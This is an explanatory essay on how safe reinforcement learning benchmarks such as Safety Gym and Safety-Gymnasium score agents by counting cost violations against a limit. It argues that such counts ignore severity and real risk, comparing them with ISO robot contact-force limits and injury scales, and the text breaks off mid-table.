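# What counting safety violations in simulated benchmarks misses about real risk

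## How simulated benchmarks score safety

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a software agent to carry out a task while obeying rules about what it must not do. Researchers compare training methods using benchmarks, which are collections of simulated tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. The best known are Safety Gym, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, built at Peking University. In both, the trained agent steers a simulated robot, and the software adds a point for every moment at which the robot breaks a rule. The agent passes if its average number of points per run stays within a limit. These scores are good at distinguishing training methods, but much more support is needed to treat them as a sign of how dangerous the robot would be outside the simulator.

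Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a set of distance readings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. A training algorithm adjusts the network to favour actions that led to higher return, and repeats this over millions of steps. An untrained agent has not yet learned which actions are dangerous, so it drives into things during training. In a simulator this does no damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected simulators to prove inadequate for some problems, especially those that involve people. They thought training would then move into the real world,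 where a mistake made while learning is as bad as one made afterwards. They built Safety Gym to measure progress on safe exploration, the problem of avoiding dangerous mistakes while learning.

### Constraints instead of penalties

Ray and colleagues measure reward for the task and cost for safety separately, and set a limit on the cost. They give two reasons for not taking the obvious approach of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever dangerous behaviour occurs. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a well-chosen fixed penalty does not keep the agent within safe limits while it is still learning.

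The formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process describes a world in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The constrained kind adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost function, the problem that Safety Gym poses is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

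Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at time step t, and T is the last step of the episode. 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, given random starting layouts and any randomness in its own choices. The episodic cost is the sum of costs over one episode, and d is the cost limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average episodic cost is no more than d.

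The ceiling applies to an average, so single episodes may go over it as long as others stay far enough under. The formula also deliberately gives a policy no credit for pushing its average cost further below d. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the number no longer makes the system usefully safer, and d is meant to mark that point. They point out that the formalism can also express stricter demands, such as a ceiling on the probability of a very costly episode or a separate ceiling for every state, but the benchmark uses the plain average. In *CRAX*, a newer suite, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in the literature.

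The Safety Gym paper records an old objection to constraints. Somebody has to write the cost function, and if they write it badly, the agent can satisfy its constraint and still be dangerous. Constraints then move the problem of specifying good behaviour without solving it. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that prohibitions should carry over between jobs better than goals do, since a rule against striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. This is a reasonable defence of constraints in general, but it doesn't support any particular cost function, and the ones in Safety Gym are very simple.

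### What Safety Gym counts

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo is a four-legged walker with three controls per leg. Each robot can attempt any of three tasks: move to a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box into a series of goal areas (Push). The things to avoid are scattered around the arena.

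| Element | What it is in the simulator | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical substance | Entering it |
| Vase | A small movable block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, immovable obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | Any button other than the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

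Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty, which makes 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing unsafe and are used for debugging. The other 18 form the benchmark itself, with a moderate number of unsafe elements at level 1 and many, packed closely together, at level 2. The software rearranges the layout at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The level 1 Goal environments also contain one vase, and the level 1 Push environments one pillar, but hitting either does not count as a violation.

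By default, the cost at each time step is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 if it is not. The software can report a separate cost for each kind of element, but in their experiments Ray and colleagues combined these into one signal that equals 1 for an unsafe interaction of any kind. Each time step with a cost above zero counts as one violation, so the episodic cost is the number of violations in the episode. It lies between 0 and 1,000 because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robot hits. Suppose a robot takes 12 steps to cross a hazard circle and later leans against a vase for 8 steps. Its episodic cost is 20. If the vase had stood inside the circle and the robot had touched it while crossing, the cost would have been 12.

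The researchers compute two averages and a rate from these counts. The average return measures how well the agent does its task. The average episodic cost is what the limit constrains. The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of training steps, and it measures how much the agent misbehaved while learning. Because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, multiplying the cost rate by 1,000 gives the average episodic cost over the whole of training. The experiments used a limit of 25, so a training run that kept to the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

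Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and defend it. They write that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that equal sums of cost "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. The remark about equal risk is important because it is a claim about danger, while the rest of the scoring scheme requires only a claim about rule-following. They offer no measurement to support the claim about danger.

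Under the ranking rule, every agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it. An agent that averages 25.1 violations therefore ranks below one that averages 24.9, however much better it was at the task. Between two agents within the limit that have trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The average episodic cost of the finished policy does not affect this comparison. The paper presents this as one sensible rule among several and acknowledges that other situations may call for other rules.

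So that algorithms can be compared across environments, each score is divided by the score of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard training algorithm that ignores safety violations. For safety, only the excess over the limit is divided, so a policy that averages 24 violations, which is within the limit, gets the same score as one that averages none. Both score zero, the best possible.

Most of the algorithms that did well here, and many of the baselines in later papers, use the Lagrangian method. It turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty from the return. The penalty is the average cost minus the limit, multiplied by a weight λ. Nobody could choose a suitable λ in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues,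 2023), a shared library of safe learning algorithms, lists nine under "primal-dual", the technical name for this family. *SGPC* (2026) compares its method with five established ones on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and four of the five are Lagrangian.

The first results show that the benchmark is useful for comparing algorithms. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty kept only 24% of plain PPO's return but cut excess cost to 2.6% of plain PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to enforce constraints at every update, kept 78% of the return and 59% of the excess cost. CPO had looked better than Lagrangian methods in a 2017 paper whose first author was Joshua Achiam. Achiam also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, and its common set of tasks let him and his colleagues overturn that finding. If each paper had used its own environments, the reversal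 might have taken years to come to light.

### Safety-Gymnasium and the suites in use now

OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no further updates, according to the project's notes as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* entry. A software package it depended on also lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on a current version of MuJoCo. They added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and new tasks such as circling inside a boundary. In other new tasks, the agent must work from camera images, or several agents each control part of one body. In another group of environments, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball, and cost accrues whenever chosen joints of the forefinger leave a permitted range. One of those joints can swing 20 degrees either way, but the rule allows only 10. They also published 16 algorithms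 and tested them across 54 environments.

Later papers may use the velocity tasks more than any other addition. In these tasks, a simulated body earns reward by moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which its speed is above a threshold. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) gives thresholds of 3.2096 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 0.2282 for Swimmer. Without a penalty for cost, PPO exceeds the threshold almost constantly, and on HalfCheetah it averaged about 933 violations in 1,000 steps. Ji and colleagues report that adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut cost on the velocity tasks by 98% and reward by 45%.

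Cost is more prominent in Safety-Gymnasium than in Safety Gym. Safety Gym returned it inside a bundle of extra information, whereas Safety-Gymnasium, according to its documentation, returns it at every step as a separate output alongside the reward. In the published tables, Ji and colleagues also divide average episodic cost by the limit, so any value up to 1.00 complies. When the Point robot drives to goals at level 1, for instance, plain PPO averaged a return of 26.32 and a cost of 48.20. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, a close relative of PPO, averaged 18.99 and 22.87. With a limit of 25, the table lists the second algorithm's return as 0.72, as a fraction of PPO's, and its cost as 0.91. Scores that breach the limit are printed in grey and scores that comply in black, with green for the policy that has the highest reward among those that comply. The caption adds that lower costs are better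 "when beyond the threshold of 1.00". The colours follow the objective of the CMDP, which is to maximise reward within the cost limit, and a reader who skims the table sees a pass or a fail.

Safety-Gymnasium is now the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control, according to Tomilin and colleagues. *SGPC* uses eight of its tasks and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses ten. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses tasks from the original Safety Gym. Some researchers combine suites, as *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by adding Bullet Safety Gym, another set of simulated robots, and MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Other benchmarks set different kinds of tasks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) offers nine environments based on industrial planning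 and scheduling, on the grounds that most existing suites concern robotics and control. In *OmniPiano* (2026), robotic hands play the piano while keeping quantities such as actuator power low. CRAX runs whole training loops on a graphics processor, and its developers estimate that an evaluation they finished in two weeks would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Some of its costs also vary with severity, so moving deep into a forbidden zone incurs a higher cost than touching the edge. Despite this variety, the scoring procedure has barely changed. Researchers add up the costs in each episode, average the totals over episodes, and compare the average with a limit, most often 25.

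### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers who certify machines use safety terms more strictly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

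A moving robot arm in a warehouse is a hazard, and a broken wrist is a harm. To estimate the risk, an engineer needs to know how often people stand within reach, how often the arm moves when they do, how likely they are to step back in time, and how hard the arm hits. A slow, padded arm in a busy aisle can carry more or less risk than a fast steel one in a room that people enter twice a year, and the engineer needs those quantities to tell which.

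A benchmark violation corresponds to only one part of this, roughly the hazardous event. It marks a moment when a simulated robot was in a place, or touching an object, that it should have avoided. (The circles that Safety Gym calls "hazards" are hazards in the engineers' sense only by stipulation, since nothing in them could hurt anybody.) An indicator cost records only whether a violation occurred, so it omits both severity and the chance that the event leads to harm. A policy that averages 20 violations per episode gets the same benchmark score whether one violation in 10,000 would injure someone or one in ten would. The first rate would mean an injury every 500 episodes, and the second would mean two injuries per episode.

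Ray and colleagues cite the engineering literature and describe safety work as avoiding harm, which in practice means avoiding hazards. This is a sound design principle because a machine that never enters a hazardous situation cannot cause harm through it. The difficulty arises when machines occasionally enter such situations, which a limit above zero permits.

The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC therefore advise writers to avoid "safe" as a descriptive adjective wherever it adds no information, because readers are likely to think it promises freedom from risk. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Benchmark papers do not follow this advice. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its episodic cost is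 below 25, and by that definition PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was safe in 96% of their environments. They state the definition openly, so the usage misleads nobody who reads the methods section, but people can easily quote the 96% figure without the definition.

### From a low count to low risk

The benchmarks' designers had more modest aims than the word "safety" suggests. OpenAI's 2019 release announcement, *Safety Gym*, describes a set of tools for measuring progress and a standardised way of comparing algorithms. The accompanying paper calls the environments "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety problems in robotics, and it leaves the choice of limit to the system's designer. Ji and colleagues also aim to make evaluation and comparison easier, and they warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications.

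Comparing algorithms this way requires little realism. Both algorithms face the same arena, limit and physics, so a simulated floor that is too slippery affects both and usually leaves their ranking unchanged. The hazard circles don't have to represent real hazards, because the benchmark tests whether an algorithm can pursue one quantity while holding down another, and any constraint that is hard enough to satisfy will test that. A reader who rejects every claim about real danger can still learn from the tables that CPO overshoots the limit.

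On the stronger reading of the same table, a robot controlled by a policy that averaged fewer violations than the limit allows would pose little risk. The papers make this inference seem natural by introducing their subject with self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids, and the remark that equal costs typically mean equal risk comes close to stating it. The inference rests on seven premises.

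1. Each counted step stands for a like amount of harm. The indicator gives 1 to a step inside a painted circle and 1 to a step in contact with a moving object, and the sum treats them as interchangeable.

2. The limit marks an acceptable amount of that harm. In the formula, d is a number that the experimenter supplies.

3. The average represents the whole spread. The constraint holds for the mean over episodes, and the premise is that no episode, and no stretch within an episode, was so much worse than the mean that it would change the verdict.

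4. The agent did useful work while it kept its count low. A robot that parks in an empty corner of an arena without moving obstacles has an episodic cost of zero.

5. Steps with no violation were safe. A robot that passes a millimetre from a vase at full speed scores 0 for that step, as does a robot standing still on the far side of the arena.

6. The researchers ran enough episodes to see the events that matter. Serious accidents in well-run systems are rare, and a short test can miss a rare event entirely.

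7. The simulator matches the machine. The count describes a policy acting on simulated sensors, motors and surroundings, and the claim concerns real ones.

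## What one counted violation stands for

Ray and colleagues wrote that equal sums of cost "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk" when deciding whether a training measure should include every violation or only the excess over the limit. They included every violation because a violation seems just as bad in an episode that ends under the limit as in one that ends over it. That is sensible for a single kind of violation, but ranking the danger of two policies by their counts requires a much stronger claim, that any 20 violations carry about as much risk as any other 20.

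Writing out the sum shows where the stronger claim can fail. Suppose a policy commits $N_k$ violations of kind $k$ per episode, and each of them causes an expected harm $h_k$, meaning the probability of injury or damage weighted by how bad it would be. The expected harm per episode is then

$$H = \sum_k N_k h_k = N\,\bar{h},$$

where N is the total count and $\bar{h}$ is the average harm per violation. The benchmark reports N. Two policies with the same N are equally dangerous only if $\bar{h}$ is also the same for both. That is true if every kind of violation does equal harm, or if both policies break the rules in the same proportions and at similar speeds.

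The assumption holds well for some costs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) distinguishes costs such as wear or resource use from costs such as a collision with a person. If the cost is battery charge, every unit is worth the same and the total is exactly what the operator cares about, whereas collisions don't add up in this way.

The word "typically" may also be fair for two similar algorithms on one task, since their agents probably meet the same obstacles in much the same way. But training gives an agent no reason to keep $\bar{h}$ steady. An agent allowed 25 violations learns to commit them where they earn the most reward, however harmful they are. Moving faster can even lower the count while raising the danger. A robot that crosses a hazard circle in 20 steps adds 20 to the count. At twice the speed it adds only 10, but it has four times the kinetic energy.

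### One point for everything

Safety Gym's source code partly grades violations by severity. In *engine.py*, the file that builds the environments, the settings assign a cost of 1 for touching a vase, plus 1 for each metre per second at which the vase moves. A robot that sends a vase sliding at 2 metres per second would therefore incur a cost of 3 in that step. But another setting, on by default, reduces every cost to 1 or 0, so a nudge and a hard knock receive the same cost. Simultaneous violations also count as one, so a robot already inside a hazard circle can hit a vase there without increasing its cost for that step.

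Logging the simulated forces would not fix this. The vases and the moving "gremlins" both have a default density of 0.001. In the metric units that MuJoCo normally uses, water has a density of 1,000, and each object, a cube 20 centimetres wide, weighs about 8 milligrams. A robot that rams such a vase meets almost no resistance, so the recorded force would be a poor guide to what happens to a real vase, let alone a real ankle. The designers needed objects that move when a robot touches them, and weight hardly matters for that.

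In the velocity tasks, HalfCheetah incurs the same cost at 3.3 metres per second, just over its threshold, as at 6.4, although it has nearly four times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the developers set each threshold at half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. The threshold therefore depends on how fast one algorithm learned to run, not on what happens when the body falls or hits something. The developers later lowered the humanoid's threshold from 2.3475 to 1.4149 and raised the one for Hopper, a one-legged body, from 0.37315 to 0.7402. A humanoid that jogs at 2 metres per second throughout a 1,000-step episode has no violations under the old threshold and 1,000 under the new one.

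### Collisions that cost nothing

Some collisions aren't counted at all, such as those with the vase in level 1 Goal and the pillar in level 1 Push. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the robot has 16 distance readings reserved for vases, so it can detect the vase and still drive through it at any speed without adding to the count. At level 2, which has ten vases, the same collision is a violation, because touching or moving any vase adds cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page.

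Leaving the vase unpenalised at level 1 is reasonable in a benchmark, since it makes the scene more varied without making the constraint harder. But an agent can then get a perfect score at level 1 while breaking the vase in every episode.

CRAX's version of the pushing task has a comparable gap. Tomilin and colleagues add cost only when the robot itself touches a hazard, and the block it pushes passes through hazards freely. A warehouse robot following that rule could avoid touching people but still push a pallet into them. The most important gap for harm is the absence of people. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that constraints for work alongside humans are paramount and that Safety-Gymnasium does not fully include them. Any statement about injury therefore has to rest on evidence other than the score.

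### How robot engineers grade a contact

Engineers who place robot arms beside people also have to decide which contacts are acceptable, and they do it by measuring force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists the maximum force and pressure a robot may exert on different regions of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material.

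The specification treats trapping and bumping separately. If a robot squeezes a hand against a table, the person cannot pull away and the lower limit applies. If it knocks a hand that is free to recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second, the limit is twice as high. The same allowance applies to most other body regions, but not to the face, forehead or skull.

| Body region | Force limit when trapped | Force limit for a brief blow | Pressure limit when trapped |
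|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given | 110 N/cm² (jaw muscle) |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² (breastbone) |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² (thigh muscle) |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 220 N/cm² (shin) |

To check a real robot, an engineer fixes a measuring device at the place where contact could happen. The device has a force sensor behind a spring that is as stiff as the body region, a rubber pad in front to imitate soft tissue, and a pressure-sensitive film. The robot then runs into it at working speed. The engineer compares the peak force in the first half second with the limit for a brief blow, and the force remaining after that with the limit for trapping, then reads the pressure from the film. If the robot fails, the engineer usually slows it down, pads it or rounds off its edges.

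The specification also includes a simple model for estimating the force in advance. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring. If the robot has effective mass $m_R$, the body part has effective mass $m_H$ and stiffness $k$, and they meet at speed $v$, then the energy that goes into the contact and the peak force are

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}.$$

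This model can be used to score two imaginary robots both ways. Each weighs 60 kilograms and has 20 violations in an episode. Robot A spends 20 steps with one wheel over the edge of a forbidden zone, moving at 0.15 metres per second with nobody nearby. Robot B does the same for 15 steps, then hits a person on the shin at 1.5 metres per second and stays in contact for 5 steps. For the lower leg, the specification gives an effective mass of 75 kilograms (a standing person's whole weight) and a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre.

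| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 20 |
| Highest speed during a violation | 0.15 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Robot's kinetic energy at that speed | 0.7 J | 67.5 J |
| Energy that goes into a person | 0 J | 37.5 J |
| Peak force on a person | 0 N | about 2,100 N |

The two robots tie on the benchmark, but robot B's contact force of about 2,100 newtons is about eight times the limit of 260 newtons for a brief blow to the lower leg. It would have had to slow to about 0.18 metres per second to comply. Robot A would have complied even if someone had been standing at the edge of the zone, with a peak force of about 210 newtons. The figure for robot B is rough, because the spring model suits light contacts and real tissue does not stay springy under heavy ones, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its accuracy.

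The limits also have weaknesses. The pressure values come from a single study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The specification uses the 75th percentile of those readings, so contact at the limit would be painful for many people, and the sample did not include children or frail people. The values use the onset of pain as a cautious proxy for injury, and they do not cover burns, cuts from a tool or dropped loads. The method was written for industrial arms, so applying it to a wheeled robot, as in the example above, goes beyond its intended use.

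### Scales for injuries in crashes

Crash researchers grade the injury itself. The Abbreviated Injury Scale, maintained by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, rates each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal, and currently untreatable). Researchers often summarise a casualty by the rating of that person's worst injury. Police officers in the United States, who cannot examine people medically at the roadside, use a coarser five-letter scale that runs from K for killed to O for no apparent injury.

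Laboratories connect these scales to physical measurements. In a crash test, sensors in a dummy's head record its acceleration, and engineers use the record to calculate a number called the Head Injury Criterion. Risk curves fitted to data from earlier impact tests then convert that number into the probability of a head injury at or above a chosen severity, as the definition of risk requires.

The injury scale is a ranking, so a level 4 injury is not twice as bad as a level 2. It also mainly reflects the threat to life, which means a hand injury that ends a surgeon's career can rate low.

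### Named hazards in robots that follow instructions

Newer work on robots has kept the summed cost but made the hazards more realistic. *SafeVLA* (Zhang et al., 2025), from a Peking University group that includes some of Safety-Gymnasium's developers, trains a vision-language-action model under constraints. This kind of model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. The simulated robot moves around furnished homes to find and fetch objects, and the paper names five kinds of hazard: tight corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, precariously placed objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

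This is a clear improvement on painted circles, because each name suggests a way something could go wrong. It also allows finer control than a single total. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a CMDP with a separate budget for each safety cost. With separate budgets, a designer can forbid the robot to offset contact with a stove by bumping into fewer walls.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method cut the cumulative cost of violations, combined across all hazards, by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, while the task success rate rose by 3.85%. About 16 of every 100 units of cost remain. Suppose that 98 of the original 100 came from scraping along corners and 2 from touching a stove. The total reduction could be the same whether the robot stopped touching the stove entirely, which would remove the serious harm, or touched it as often as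 before and only scraped corners less, which would leave all of that harm in place. The percentage is good evidence that the training method reduces the quantity it was designed to reduce. To learn about harm, a reader would need the remaining 16 units broken down by hazard, with some indication of how hard each contact was.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a cumulative safety cost 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks. It lacked a cost label for every time step, so it used a vision-language model to score the safety of camera images against a written rubric. This can bring severity into training, since such a model can tell a knife from a cushion, but what a unit of cost means then depends partly on how another model scores the scene. *VLSA* (2025) objects that methods like SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective and have no explicit mechanism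 to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. If so, nothing in SafeVLA guarantees that the remaining violations are mild.

### Whether costs should be graded

Still, the plain indicator is easy to write and check, because the programmer only has to say which situations are forbidden. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, from the research group of the video game company Ubisoft, recommends restricting constrained problems to indicator costs for this reason. The result is also easy to read. An average of 25 violations in 1,000 steps means the robot broke a rule 2.5% of the time, and a designer can judge that figure without knowing any physics.

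Indicators are also hard for researchers to tune in favour of their own algorithm. If every research group chose its own severity weights, a group whose algorithm tends to clip vases but avoids moving objects could give vases a low weight. When every violation counts as 1, the same arbitrary rule at least applies to both algorithms in a comparison.

A more basic objection to grading than the risk of cheating is that severity weights are judgements. The injury scale rates a minor injury 1 and a critical one 5, so adding up the ratings makes 25 minor injuries look five times worse than one critical injury. The US Department of Transportation's 2013 guidance for cost-benefit analysis values a minor injury at 0.003 of a death and a critical one at 0.593. On those weights, the 25 minor injuries total 0.075, and the critical injury is about eight times worse. Most people would agree with the second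 answer, but it rests on a view about how much people would give up to avoid each outcome rather than on a measurement.

CRAX shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In its Goal task, the cost of entering a round hazard zone rises in proportion to how far inside the robot is. In its Pathway task, where a walking robot has to step around such zones, the cost rises with the square of the depth. With equal weights, a robot halfway to the centre of a zone would incur a cost of 0.5 in Goal and 0.25 in Pathway. A collision with a solid obstacle has the same cost at any speed. CRAX therefore grades entry into zones that have no physical substance but not solid collisions, which is the reverse of what an estimate of injury would need. For speed limits, it offers an optional cost that grows with the excess speed, but the default is 1 or 0.

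Grading violations is also useful in training, because an agent can't learn from an indicator whether a violation was nearly avoided or was deep and prolonged. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost signals partly explain why none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A researcher can train on a graded cost for this reason and still publish a plain count.

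The indicator also relies on a judgement about weights, because it gives every violation a cost of 1. This escapes scrutiny because people don't notice it is a choice, but few would defend it if asked directly whether entering a painted circle is as bad as hitting a pedestrian.

A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the unweighted measurements. Safety Gym has separate cost signals, so a table of violations by kind would take almost no extra work. Adding the speed at each contact would take a few more lines of code, and if the simulated masses are realistic, the researcher could also add energy and force. Readers could then apply the ISO limits, an injury curve or their own weights, and robots A and B would no longer tie.

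## What the cost limit permits

Even if every violation did the same harm, somebody would still have to decide how many to allow. Ray and colleagues left that decision to "the human designer of the system". They list the limit of 25 used in their own experiments among the training settings, next to the network size, and give no reason for it.

### Ninety seconds an hour

A policy that averages exactly 25 violations breaks a rule 2.5% of the time, or 90 seconds in an hour and 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift. These figures are the same whatever the length of a step.

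Step length affects how much time 25 violations take up. In Safety Gym's default settings, the simulator runs ten physics updates for each action, and with the Point robot each update covers 0.002 seconds. A step therefore lasts 0.02 seconds, an episode 20 seconds, and 25 violations half a second. An hour holds 180 such episodes, so the limit allows 4,500 violations per hour. In the velocity tasks, a HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds and a Hopper step 0.008 seconds, so the same limit allows HalfCheetah 1.25 seconds of speeding per episode and Hopper 0.2 seconds.

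Whether 90 seconds of violation an hour is acceptable depends on the rule. A cleaning robot could have one wheel over a painted line for that long without anyone minding, but no hospital would keep a robot that pressed against patients for 90 seconds of every hour.

### The limits researchers choose

Many later researchers adopted a limit of 25. Ji and colleagues used it for most of the algorithms in their OmniSafe library, and Tomilin and colleagues use it in CRAX. *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a rate per step, with 0.025 for the Goal task and 0.02 for both the Button task and a driving simulator. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, sets the limit to zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets a separate limit for each task. The table converts these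 limits to a common scale.

| Who set it | Where it applies | Limit per 1,000 steps | Violation time per hour at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All tasks | 0 | 0 s |
| Ji and colleagues | Model-based algorithms | 1 | 3.6 s |
| Li and colleagues | Velocity tasks | 5 | 18 s |
| Li and colleagues | Goal | 20 | 72 s |
| Kwon and colleagues | Button, driving | 20 | 72 s |
| Ray and colleagues | All tasks | 25 | 90 s |
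| Kwon and colleagues | Goal | 25 | 90 s |
| Li and colleagues | Push | 35 | 126 s |
| Li and colleagues | Button | 40 | 144 s |

Kwon and colleagues allow fewer violations on Button than on Goal, while Li and colleagues allow twice as many on Button as on Goal. Li and colleagues say limits should rise with task difficulty, because a loose limit makes an easy task trivial and a tight one makes a hard task impossible.

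How hard it is to meet a cost limit of 25 depends on the task. On two of CRAX's eight tasks at the easiest level, plain PPO stayed under the limit even though it ignores cost, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence of safe learning. On one of them, it also had the highest return of any policy within the limit, which makes it the winner under Tomilin and colleagues' scoring. In OmniSafe's results, plain PPO averaged 56 violations when the Point robot drove to goals at level 1, and 374 when the Car robot pressed buttons at level 1. Getting down to 25 means removing 55% of the violations in the first case and 93% in the second.

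A test can reasonably set a higher limit for a harder task, but it would be odd for a safety rule to do so. A hospital would not let a robot hit more people just because its corridors were crowded. Li and colleagues' limits are highest for Button, which is hard partly because objects move around the arena.

Li and colleagues' main proposal is to learn the constraint from people. An annotator compares pairs of runs and marks each run as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers the cost function and the limit from the answers. This could let the people who would live with the robot decide what counts as safe, instead of the experimenter. In the robot experiments, though, a program answered in place of the annotators. It labelled each run using the benchmark's own cost and the limits in the table, so the experimenters still decided what counted as safe.

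### The count follows the limit

The choice of limit matters so much because successful algorithms incur nearly as much cost as it allows. Li and colleagues trained PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on six tasks with the limits above, then repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 for every task. In all 11 different combinations of task and limit, the average cost ended within 8% of the limit. On Button, for example, the policy averaged 38.25 violations when the limit was 40 and 18.50 when it was 20. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same pattern in CRAX, where the cost of three constrained algorithms stayed close to the limit across most of the training settings they tried.

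This is good engineering, since a designer wants an algorithm that delivers the level requested. But it also means that an average of 20 violations mostly reflects the limit the researcher set before training, and is little evidence of how cautious the policy is by nature. The average is connected to harm only if the researcher's limit is.

Return responds to the limit very differently from task to task. The next table gives the results for the same algorithm.

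| Task | Return at the lower limit | Return at the higher limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,619 (limit 5) | 2,803 (limit 20) | +7% |
| Walker2d velocity | 3,057 (limit 5) | 3,075 (limit 20) | +1% |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,876 (limit 5) | 6,248 (limit 20) | +6% |
| Push | 1.81 (limit 20) | 4.77 (limit 35) | +164% |
| Button | 2.62 (limit 20) | 8.96 (limit 40) | +242% |

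On the velocity tasks, four times as many violations brought almost no extra return. On Push and Button, the tighter limit removed most of the return. On Push, three of the four methods compared finished with returns between 1.77 and 1.90, a gap too small to mean much, but the fourth reached only 0.73. One of the three also averaged 28 violations, well over the limit. Li and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that returns on the two tasks fell to near zero for all four methods and that this made the methods indistinguishable. Even so, a researcher who had tested only at a limit of 20 would have missed large differences that appear at 35 and 40.

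### How a different limit changes the winner

Rankings that put every compliant policy above every non-compliant one are especially sensitive to the cost limit. Three of OmniSafe's results for the Car robot driving to goals at level 1 illustrate this. RCPO is another Lagrangian method, and plain TRPO ignores cost. The last three columns rank the compliant policies by return.

| Algorithm | Return | Average episodic cost | Limit 25 | Limit 30 | Limit 60 |
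|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 18.71 | 23.10 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 27.04 | 26.80 | Fails | 1st | 2nd |
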